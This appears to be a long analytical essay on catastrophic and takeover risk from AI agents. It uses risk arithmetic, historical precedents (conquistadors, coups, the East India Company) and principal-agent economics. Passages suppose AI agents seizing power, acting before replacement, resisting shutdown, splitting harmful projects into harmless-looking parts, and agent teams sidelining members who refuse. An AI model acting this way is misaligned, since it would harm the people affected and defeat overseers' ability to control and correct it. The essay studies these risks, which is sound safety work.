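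Suppose a step would be harmful, any one person in a group could take it, and each person has an independent 5% chance of thinking it would be good. The chance that someone takes it is 5% with one person, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100, even though no individual has become more reckless.

The published version of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) recommends that people who can each act alone give weight to what the others would decide, for instance by following the majority. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that acting without permission usually turns out well. The arithmetic doesn't settle this dispute, because as the number of free actors grows, harmful steps become more likely, but so do helpful steps that a cautious majority would have blocked.

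Requiring everyone to agree has the opposite effect. By one account, three officers on B-59 had to approve the use of the torpedo. If each officer had a 5% chance of wrongly approving, and they judged independently, all three would wrongly approve in one case in 8,000. But if three copies of one AI model made the decision and always judged alike, they would wrongly approve in one case in 20, as often as a single copy would, even though the process would look more cautious.

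### A simple model

A rough formula brings these ideas together:

expected catastrophes a year = number of agents × share able × share willing × chance of success

The agents can be people or AI systems. "Able" agents have the skills and access to make an attempt. "Willing" is the share of them who make one in a given year, whether from malice, on someone's orders or by mistake. The last factor is the chance that an attempt works.

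If, for illustration, one in eight million people could cause a catastrophe, a world of eight billion would contain 1,000 such people. If one in 1,000 of them tries each year, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, or 0.5 over 50 years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 50 years is about 61%. People who lived through those years without one might reasonably conclude that they had been safe, even though the chance of a catastrophe was about 39%.

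Now suppose a million agents are able to cause a catastrophe, each with the same yearly chance of doing so. The formula gives ten catastrophes a year, or about one every five weeks. If each catastrophe meant extinction, there could be only one, and it would probably come within the first few months. To keep the risk where it was with 1,000 people, each agent would have to be a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe than each of those people.

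Ability and willingness are related, though. The relevant figure is the share of capable people who are willing to cause mass death, which may be lower than the share in the general population. It takes years to become a virologist, colleagues notice odd behaviour, and laboratories can screen their staff. The case against Ivins suggests that such filters sometimes fail. Successful attacks also change the later risk, because governments respond. After the Tokyo attack, Japan banned the production and possession of sarin and set up specialised police units. The steady rate of ten catastrophes a year is therefore more an illustration of how quickly a tiny risk per agent adds up than a forecast.

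### When agents share a disposition

The arithmetic so far assumes that each agent's willingness to cause mass death is independent of the others'. This is roughly true of strangers, though ideologies and cults make some people alike, and rulers can order millions to act together. It could be quite wrong for copies of one AI model.

Suppose a million able agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to cause mass death. If their dispositions are independent, about 1,000 will be willing, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. If they all share one disposition, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million are willing, and otherwise none is. The average is 1,000 in both cases, but the danger in each depends on how many willing agents a catastrophe requires.

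| Willing agents needed | Chance of having enough if agents differ independently | Chance of having enough if all share one disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

Shared dispositions are therefore reassuring if one rogue agent could destroy the world, but alarming if it would take a great many. Humans have mostly been protected by their differences (the bottom left of the table). Anyone planning an atrocity that needs 10,000 knowing helpers has to recruit people with different consciences, some of whom will go to the police. A population of identical agents might include none that would report the plan.

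Real populations will fall somewhere in between. Copies with different instructions may act differently, and models from different companies may be alike to varying degrees. A shared disposition may also appear only in certain situations, so agents that would all behave badly under a condition that has not yet arisen would look exactly like agents that would never do so.

How much people can learn from a year without a catastrophe depends on how alike the agents are. If a million agents that differ independently run for a year without causing one, that is good evidence that the yearly risk per agent is below about three in a million. If the agents are all alike and have met only familiar situations, the same year is closer to a single observation. However, likeness also makes testing much more informative. A developer who finds a dangerous tendency by testing one copy has learned something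 about every copy, whereas a psychiatrist who examines one person learns very little about anyone else.

### How little a clean record proves

In the roughly 80 years since 1945, the world has had nuclear weapons but no catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes. If the yearly risk is a constant *r*, the chance of 80 years without such a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.7%. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. At that level of risk, the world would have a 5% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for the next 80 years.

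The record fits yearly risks below 3.7% better, so 3.7% is not a good estimate. The chance of 80 years without such an event would be 45% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%, but the record cannot separate these lower figures very well. Near misses and smaller attacks help, because they show how far attempts got and what stopped them. AI agents have been in wide use for only about two years, so their record is almost no help. By the same standard, two years without such an event are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 78%. Nobody thinks the risk is anything like that high, but the reasons come from what agents can do and how they behave, not from the two years of survival.

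Some writers think the human record is even weaker evidence than this, because any civilisation able to study its past will find no extinction there, however dangerous that past was. On this view, estimates based on history will tend to understate the risk. This effect is called the "anthropic shadow", which EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* traces to a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against the claim that history is biased in this way. An example helps show why one might agree. A woman walks across a field and then learns that it was either empty or full of landmines. She could not have observed her own death, but she still has good reason to think the field was empty, because she would probably have died if it were mined. Similarly, a civilisation with a yearly extinction risk of 10% would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance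 of lasting 80 years, while one with a risk of 0.1% would have a 92% chance. Survivors who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should therefore strongly favour the lower one.

The historical record cannot include disasters that would have left no one to record them, an effect called the anthropic shadow. This would matter if humanity's survival had been guaranteed, because survival would then be no evidence about the risk. In the same way, someone who interviews only veterans who came home can't use their survival to estimate how dangerous the war was. But humanity's survival was not guaranteed in 1945. If that is right, the record is weak evidence mainly because it is short, and it needs no further adjustment for disasters that no one could have observed.

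### How AI agents differ from people

The cases suggest that a lack of ability has held back the most dangerous people more than anything else. Aum had the will, the money and years to try, but not the ability. Willingness is rare too, since many people work with dangerous organisms and almost none use them to kill. But its rarity has never been enough protection on its own, which is a problem if AI makes ability common.

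The number of agents is the easiest factor to compare. There are far fewer AI agents than people, but cheaper computing could change that quickly.

Ability could change more abruptly. Human experts train for years and cannot pass on everything they know, which is part of why Aum's scientists failed. When a new AI model gains a skill, every copy has it at once, so a single release can raise the share of agents with that skill from almost none to almost all. However, laboratory work would still need human hands, though harm done entirely through computers would not. Unlike governments with their citizens, developers can also test a model for dangerous skills before releasing it, try to leave those skills out, or limit who may use them.

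Agents could also increase the number of people able to cause mass death. A member of the apocalyptic residual who lacks the skill to do much harm might use a model to make up for it. This could happen even if the agent is not misaligned and simply obeys its user. Refusals help, but a determined person can look for another model that does not refuse.

Unlike Torres' button-presser, an AI agent could cause extinction without wanting everyone dead. In *Agential Risks*, Torres thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to destroy humanity because people were in the way of some other goal than out of malice. An agent that no longer needed people to run its power stations could also survive human extinction. Today's agents do need people for this, so an agent that wanted to keep working would have a strong reason to keep people alive.

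On the other hand, agents have not been bullied at school, do not fear humiliation, and have no evident wish to become famous by dying. Bostrom thinks the small share of people willing to cause mass death could hardly be eliminated without re-engineering human nature worldwide. Developers have something like that power over their own models, because they can retrain every copy. They may miss a murderous tendency, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it for worse purposes. Still, people can work directly on reducing the share of willing agents, as they never could with humans.

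Obedient AI agents make this harder to judge. Asahara spent years drawing people into crimes that made it difficult for them to leave, and in the end he had about a dozen he could use for attacks. Someone with a thousand agents that follow orders would not need to convert anyone. They could also split a project into harmless-looking pieces, so that agents that would refuse the whole project might still do the parts, much as Aum's ordinary members did. An agent trained to ask what its work is for would be safer than many of those members if it got honest answers.

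The chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate, because there is no past event from which to work out how often an attempt would succeed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people, but it presents them as possibilities to avoid. Agents might avoid some of Aum's mistakes. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span that gave little thought to technical problems, and capable agents could be more patient and could try again with little effort. But Aum was able to keep trying after repeated failures, partly because the police did not test their samples until after the subway attack. Agents' actions usually leave records on computers that someone else owns, and a developer who reads those records after a first failed attempt can shut down or retrain every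 copy before a second.

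## The record of conquerors, coup leaders and dictators

Asahara needed only about a dozen people who would knowingly carry out his attacks. Ruling a country takes far more help, because people must collect taxes, guard the palace and arrest the opposition. Yet small groups have gained power over millions of people, sometimes within a couple of years. If they did it by persuading or frightening others into helping, AI agents might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take control of the world.

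### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés asked for an audience with the emperor, took him hostage in his own palace, and gave orders through him. The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlán rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took permanent control of the city.

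Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. Smallpox had already killed one emperor and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro approached the winner, Atahualpa, with a promise of peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. Pizarro ruled through Atahualpa for some months, then killed him and ruled through local allies and puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572.

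Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, tells both stories in his 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that an AI system could take over without having more power than everyone else combined. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

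Better weapons partly explain the conquistadors' victories, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquistadors' other advantage was experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Incas apparently knew nothing of the Aztecs' defeat. An AI system would have no experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. People today have been arguing about AI takeover for decades, so they are better prepared than the Incas were in at least one respect.

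### What the historians dispute

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed rulers and commanders as well as ordinary people, and the Spaniards were largely immune. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans, unlike the Aztecs, had immunity to Old World diseases.

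Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. Even if it had killed 90% of the Aztecs and Incas, he argued, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. They disagree about whether an empire that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps a tenth of its strength or collapses. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. The caveat seems worth keeping, because although Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, which supports Kokotajlo, he then lost Tenochtitlan and retook it only after the epidemic.

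The historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards won these wars. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native allies so outnumbered the conquistadors that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, about one attacker in every 80 to 200 was Spanish. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that earlier historians had already argued much of what Restall does. Their agreement, if anything, makes his case more secure.

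Restall's account undermines the idea that a tiny force can overpower an empire, but it leaves open that such a force can end up ruling one. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, had good reasons to fight the Aztecs. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and ruled their allies as well. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers end up in charge.

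The conclusion also depends on which examples are chosen. Kokotajlo notes that three such successes from one small region in one period are unlikely to be luck. But conquest was quickest where power was already concentrated. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture and whose last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

### Coups

Coup leaders take over a state that already works, so they need even fewer people than conquerors do. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and counts it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which analyzes a later version of the same data, finds 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.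 The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own criteria, lists 472 successes and 408 failures since 1945, a success rate of 54%.

That rate covers only coups that were attempted, so it does not mean that any ambitious colonel would have an even chance. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* explains that plotters strike only when they expect to win, because failure can mean prison, exile or death. Attempts are rare, at about one per country every 25 years. Most people who wanted to seize power presumably never tried, and others gave up or were caught while planning. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, but nobody knows the real total. Powell and Thyne leave plots out of their data, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

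In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts to explain why some succeed and others fail. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), he says that soldiers deciding which side to support want above all to avoid a civil war. Each soldier therefore tries to join the side he expects the others to join, even if he prefers the opposing side. This is why plotters rush to the television station. If they can convince soldiers that everyone else has already joined the coup, those soldiers may join too, even if the claim was false.

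Singh's account helps to explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though all the top officers supported it. It also fits a revolt in Niger on 29 August 2026. Soldiers tried to take the presidential palace and national television, according to allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026). But New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) reports that they never made a public statement, so other units had little reason to think they were winning. It is unclear whether the soldiers wanted to take power. The presidential guard stayed loyal, and Russian forces helped to put the revolt down.

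But expectations alone don't decide whether a coup succeeds. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of the book in The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the Turkish plotters of 2016 seized the state broadcaster and still lost. She also suggests that soldiers may believe a plotter's message because they already think the government is illegitimate. In one Ghanaian case where Singh thinks messaging nearly succeeded, loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters.

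### Why rulers depend on their staff

Dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can also remove them. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups accounted for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits of national leaders between 1945 and 2015. Dictators therefore spend much of their effort keeping insiders loyal, or too suspicious of one another to act together.

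Rulers can fall quickly when soldiers stop obeying them, as Andry Rajoelina did in Madagascar. In 2009 an elite army unit helped him take power in a coup. In October 2025, after weeks of protests led mostly by young people, soldiers from the same unit sided with the protesters and urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot. Rajoelina fled, as allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* recounts, and the military took over. He had won elections since 2009, so he was not a typical dictator, and his fall did not bring democracy.

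Other regimes found enough people to help them kill millions. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews with the help of railway workers, clerks and policemen as well as committed Nazis. In July 1942, a German police battalion was ordered to shoot some 1,500 Jews from the Polish village of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of the roughly 500 men accepted at first, although more dropped out once the shooting began. The rest took part even though they could have refused without serious consequences.

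One difference is that the soldiers in Madagascar would have been shooting at people much like their own relatives, while the policemen at Józefów had lived for years under a government that taught them to despise Jews. Singh's reasoning suggests that it also matters whether soldiers expect others to refuse, because a soldier who refuses alone may achieve nothing and be punished, while one who refuses with his whole unit is much safer. A ruler's need for staff therefore protects the people his staff care about when the staff can see one another refusing, but it has done little for minorities whom nobody in uniform would defend.

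### Malevolent leaders

The character of the person giving the orders matters too. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They think such people often rise to power and make other dangers worse, for example by inflaming international conflicts. With advanced AI, such people could threaten humanity's whole future. Althaus and Baumann therefore want to find ways to reduce their influence.

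Judging a dead dictator's personality from biographies is unreliable, and many people with the same traits never do large-scale harm. The policemen at Józefów also show that people without murderous personalities can carry out a murderous policy. Still, Althaus and Baumann's worry becomes more serious if technology can replace the people who carry out such policies. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, says that the problem could be among the best to work on, but that the group knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

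### Can history say anything about AI?

Barnett objects to the conquistador example, and he also thinks that people who worry about AI rely far too much on analogies in general and choose frightening ones. Some compare training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem charming and then attack its owner. Barnett asks why they don't compare it to raising a golden retriever. He argues that neither comparison explains much about how real AI systems work, but either can make people feel that they understand them. He expects AI systems to develop within human society, with developers who shape, inspect and select them, which would make them very different from an army arriving from overseas.

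Barnett accepts analogies as explanations. He also accepts historical cases as evidence if someone collects all the relevant ones, including counterexamples, and calculates how often each outcome occurred. By this standard, the coup data are much better evidence than the conquistadors because they include failed coups. But the coup data cover only people seizing single countries, and nobody can say how often AI agents would succeed at something they have never tried.

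The conquistadors are still useful as a counterexample to the claim that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined to take control. A single case of a weaker group taking control refutes that claim, however unusual the case, but it does not make an AI takeover likely. Some of Barnett's critics add that people who avoid analogies still have to predict systems that do not exist yet, and often rely on unstated comparisons. Barnett's own description of AI systems growing up among people, for example, sounds rather like a comparison with children.

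*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* notes that an argument by analogy works only if the two things are similar in the ways that matter to the conclusion. It is therefore useful to ask what held back human power-seekers and whether the same thing would hold back AI agents.

### Which limits would hold back AI agents?

People seeking power have always needed others' help, and today's AI agents need people for electricity and most physical work. This dependence protects people only if they notice the danger and can withdraw their help together. Cortés depended on others at every stage and still conquered the Aztec Empire, because his allies had their own reasons to help him. People might help AI agents for money, to get ahead of a competitor, or without realising what they were helping with.

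A ruler's need for subjects does not guarantee their safety, and neither does AI agents' need for human labour. The Spaniards wanted labourers and taxpayers, yet by some estimates 90% or more of the native population of the Americas died after Europeans arrived, mostly from diseases that the newcomers did not understand.

AI could reduce human rulers' need for other people's cooperation before it does the same for agents acting on their own. When part of Niger's army rebelled, the junta could call on Russian forces with no ties to the rebels. A ruler with obedient AI agents to run his surveillance, drones and tax office would depend on fewer people who could refuse. Developers could instead train agents to reject such orders, and every copy might then refuse at once, which no human army has ever done. But whoever trained the agents would make that choice, and a ruler might be able to train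 his own.

Copies of one model may act alike without communicating, so they might not need a broadcast to start a revolt, though they would still need a reason to revolt.

Death has ended or softened some of the worst tyrannies. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. AI models do not age, and anyone with the files can make another copy. At present, though, developers replace their models so often that most are in use for far less time than a dictator rules. This protects people only if the new model does not share the old one's goals. An agent that expected to be replaced might also act early, while its chances of success were still poor, and so give people a warning.

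Rivals have been the most reliable limit on conquerors. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's government, and no ruler has controlled the whole world. The British Empire at its height covered only about a quarter of the world's land. Rivals would limit AI agents too, unless those rivals shared the agents' disposition. But rivalry among people can help an outsider. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they saw the Aztecs as the greater threat, and a government that is losing to its neighbour might accept help from AI agents for the same reason.

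## Companies and states as powerful agents that people live with

Companies and states can outlive everyone who founded them and do things no individual could, such as build an airliner or fight a war. Their goals often clash with the interests of the people around them. If capable agents with the wrong goals tend to take control of the future, some company or state should arguably be well on its way to doing so.

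### The objection from corporations

Grace tests the basic argument for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". It then runs roughly as follows:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because organisations that do so are useful to their owners.
2. Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody can specify human values exactly, and a simpler goal, such as maximising revenue, may work well until the corporation is powerful enough to pursue it at everyone else's expense. Even if someone found a safe goal, nobody knows how to make a corporation pursue exactly that goal.
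3. Corporations can outthink individuals, so they will gain more money and power than people have, and will eventually control the future.

A few details of the original argument, such as the role of machine learning, don't apply to companies, but Grace doesn't think it depends on them. She accepts that companies seek power and cause real problems, but she thinks people and other organisations can more or less keep those problems under control, and very few people expect companies to end humanity.

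If the premises fit companies as well as AI systems, but the conclusion is false for companies, then the premises aren't enough to establish the conclusion for AI. This doesn't show that AI is safe, but anyone defending the argument has to name a difference between companies and AI, add it as a premise, and show that it holds for AI systems. Grace mentions some possible differences, such as that companies consist of people, who can rein them in, and that companies may not be clever or coherent enough to take over.

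### Do the differences hold for AI agents?

A company needs the cooperation of employees who have consciences, families and a fear of prison. Its directors would also die in any catastrophe that killed everyone. AI agents have no such stake, though developers try to train them to refuse harmful work. If that training carried over to teams of agents, the agents might restrain their organisation much as employees restrain a company.

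In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents with roles such as manager or cost analyst. In ten tasks, the agents gave business advice in scenarios that drew on real cases in which American regulators had punished companies. For example, they advised a regional bank on how to increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. In two more tasks, the agents wrote software. One of these programs had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

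On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. With the main model, single agents' advice scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. But refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference, which was still 2.3 points when the researchers left out every refusal. Agents working on one small part of a task tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole task.

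Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and claim only that such cases exist. Human companies also work around employees who object. But an employee whose colleagues ignore them can resign, or go to the police or a newspaper. An ignored agent usually can't, unless its owner has given it someone to report to. So this difference seems to hold, although developers could narrow it.

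Companies are also limited to human speed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can do far more than one person if it can divide the work into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute. Adding people may not make up for individual ability either. Ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't match Einstein, and in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. AI agents don't have to work at human speed, so they can work faster than companies on tasks done on a computer. This advantage matters less when agents must wait for a building permit or a harvest.

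Poor coordination is a less convincing difference between organisations and groups of AI agents. Employees look after their own careers and spend much of their time finding out what everyone else is doing. Copies of one model might avoid some of this. But the teams of agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment also coordinated badly, which made them more harmful because well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A badly coordinated organisation may still do a lot of damage, even if it can't take over the world.

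AI agents can be copied in a way that companies can't. An owner with enough computers can double a population of agents in an afternoon. A successful company takes years to double in size, and its new employees differ from its existing ones.

Finally, companies need customers, banks and courts. A company goes bankrupt without customers, and a judge can freeze its accounts. Most AI agents currently depend on people even more than companies do, because they own nothing and someone else pays for their computing. For now this dependence counts against the argument that AI agents pose an existential risk, though it would count for less if institutions stopped needing people as workers and customers.

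The best premises to add are therefore that AI agents act quickly and can be copied. Both are already true, and we can't tell from the record of companies how people would cope with them. But speed and copying make a failure faster and larger; they don't make agents more likely to want power.

### Are companies and states really under control?

Some people reply to Grace that companies would threaten humanity's survival if nobody restrained them. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes and denying the danger long after they knew that smoking kills. Governments don't let companies keep nuclear weapons, so the fact that no company has started a nuclear war is weak evidence that companies would be safe without government control.

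States are a harder test, because no higher authority can reliably enforce rules on them. They own all the world's nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by mistake. Their policies have also killed people on a scale that no company has matched. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. No state has ruled everyone or lasted forever, but new technology could change both. If so, it is not absurd to conclude from Grace's substitution that powerful organisations with the wrong goals are dangerous, and that people have avoided the worst partly through luck. This is a strong reply about catastrophes in general, but a weaker one about extinction or a permanent loss of control, which no state has yet caused.

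Companies and states can also support a more hopeful view. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has warned that we lack examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default*, Bowkis (2025) answers that people already control states and large companies, imperfectly but mostly to humanity's benefit, even though these organisations can do far more than any individual.

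Hinton's defenders could say that a state isn't more intelligent than people in the relevant sense. People make all of its plans, so other people can usually understand them, whereas a population of AI agents might make plans that no person could understand.

Bowkis also concedes that individuals don't control these organisations directly, but rely on other powerful organisations to reward and penalise them, as when governments impose sanctions on a state or the European Union passes laws to curb misinformation on social media. He therefore suggests setting AI systems against each other. In a method called debate, two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a human judge. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to get away with, which would make honesty the best strategy. Bowkis accepts that the judge might not be able to follow a debate between very advanced systems. The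 method also assumes that the two models really are opponents.

### The English East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 as a trading business. In 1757 its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early nineteenth century it had a private army of 250,000 men, according to Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money* (2019). Its London headquarters was a small office five windows wide, according to a review from the Lowy Institute.

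In *The East India Company*, the historian William Dalrymple (2015) writes that the company succeeded because Mughal India had broken up into small competing states, European armies had better weapons, and the British Parliament supported it. Like Cortés, the company benefited from its opponents' divisions.

In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal. The famine that followed killed between one and ten million of the region's roughly 30 million people. The East India Company did not cause the drought, and it made some attempts to stop people hoarding and exporting grain. But it kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

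Parliament stepped in when the East India Company ran out of money. The company's share price crashed in 1769, and in 1772 it asked the government for help. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020), the plunder of Bengal contributed to the crash, and the company had to accept more parliamentary scrutiny in exchange for its rescue. An act of 1773 set rules for how it governed, but they didn't work well. Another act in 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. The company kept ruling much of India until 1858, when the Crown took over after a large rebellion, and it dissolved in 1874.

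Parliament therefore took eight years from the grant of tax rights to regulate the company's government of Bengal, 19 years to supervise it properly, and 93 years to remove it from power. One reason was distance, since a letter could take six months to arrive. Another was that several members of Parliament had a financial interest in the company, as a review in The Quint of Dalrymple's later book notes. Officials who came home rich also bought seats in Parliament, while the people who starved had no vote.

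Holding anyone responsible was hard too. Edmund Burke led a prosecution of Hastings, who was acquitted after a seven-year trial. According to LSE Review of Books, Dalrymple thinks Burke prosecuted the wrong man.

The company had most of the features that supposedly make companies safe. It consisted of people, worked slowly, and needed customers and a charter, but it still taxed a starving province. Parliament did eventually bring it under control, which supports Bowkis's point, because Parliament was more powerful and could withhold money and the charter. But Parliament's control did not free Indians, who remained under British rule until 1947.

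Eight years would be a very long delay with AI. Eight years ago, in 2018, no language model could reliably write a coherent page.

### The principal-agent problem

The company's directors in London had trouble controlling it too. They couldn't see what their officials in India were doing, and many of those officials made fortunes from bribes and private trade. The directors (the principal) had the same principal-agent problem with their officials (the agents) that the owner of a small firm has with her bookkeeper.

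Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that will earn her $100,000 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80% if the manager works hard and 50% if he doesn't, and he would want $10,000 to make the extra effort worthwhile. If the owner could watch him work, she could pay him exactly that. If she can see only whether the project succeeds, she has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work makes him 30 percentage points more likely to get it, so the bonus must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $33,300. He will collect it 80% of the time, so he will receive about $26,700 on average. The extra $16,700, which he earns because she can't see how hard he works, is called an agency rent.

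The owner can reduce this cost by auditing the manager's work, making him liable for failure, hiring a competitor who will accept less, or threatening to dismiss him. Parliament struggled to use any of these methods on the East India Company. Bengal was too far away to audit, the courts convicted no one of importance, the company had a monopoly, and its collapse would have ruined too many people in Britain.

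Contracts help less than one might expect, because nobody can write down everything that might happen. A contract to buy peas may not state what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggested in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an AI system's goal is incomplete in much the same way. Courts and customs help fill the gaps in a human contract, but an AI agent has to work out what its owner would have wanted, and it may get this wrong without being disloyal.

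Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling agents work badly for AI agents. People can't audit agents that do too much too quickly, and an owner who checks every step loses the benefit of having an agent. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they might fail in the same ways. Bonuses and fines don't motivate an agent that doesn't care about money. Developers could train agents to care about it, but that would create the conflict of interest that bonuses and fines are meant to solve. An agent that valued its freedom might fear punishment, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Even dismissing an agent can be too disruptive if it is doing critical work.

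Kolt's argument about punishing agents is convincing, but the people who own and develop them still care about money and reputation. Holding those people liable could therefore provide much of the deterrence, if a court can find out whose agent caused the harm.

Holding someone responsible for what AI agents do could be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the one that approved the plan. Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every agent's actions to a person. They also want it to give legal standing to companies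 that people own and AI agents run.

Agents that delegate to other agents lengthen the chain of delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' tools for principal-agent problems apply between AI agents as well as between agents and people. Small losses can add up along the chain. If each of five agents delivered 95% of what the one above it wanted, and the losses multiplied, the owner would get about 77% of what she wanted.

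### How far does the economics carry over to AI?

Economists have studied agency problems for decades, and their models rarely end in disaster. *What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, at the expense of what people really want. Some systems also seek influence for themselves, until people can no longer take back control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that he knew of no research on agency that supported such an outcome.

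Hanson expects agency losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If agents become twice as productive, their rents and the waste might double too, but the owner would still come out ahead. Researchers have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and noisy results, but greater intelligence isn't one of them. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, yet usually predict modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to explain why.

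Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk*, looked at whether this research counts against the danger. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't require unusually large agency rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones, build up wealth and influence over time, and use both against people later. The economic models measure how much an agent takes, not what it does with the money, so a manager's agency rent is the same even if he spends his bonus on a gun and shoots the owner.

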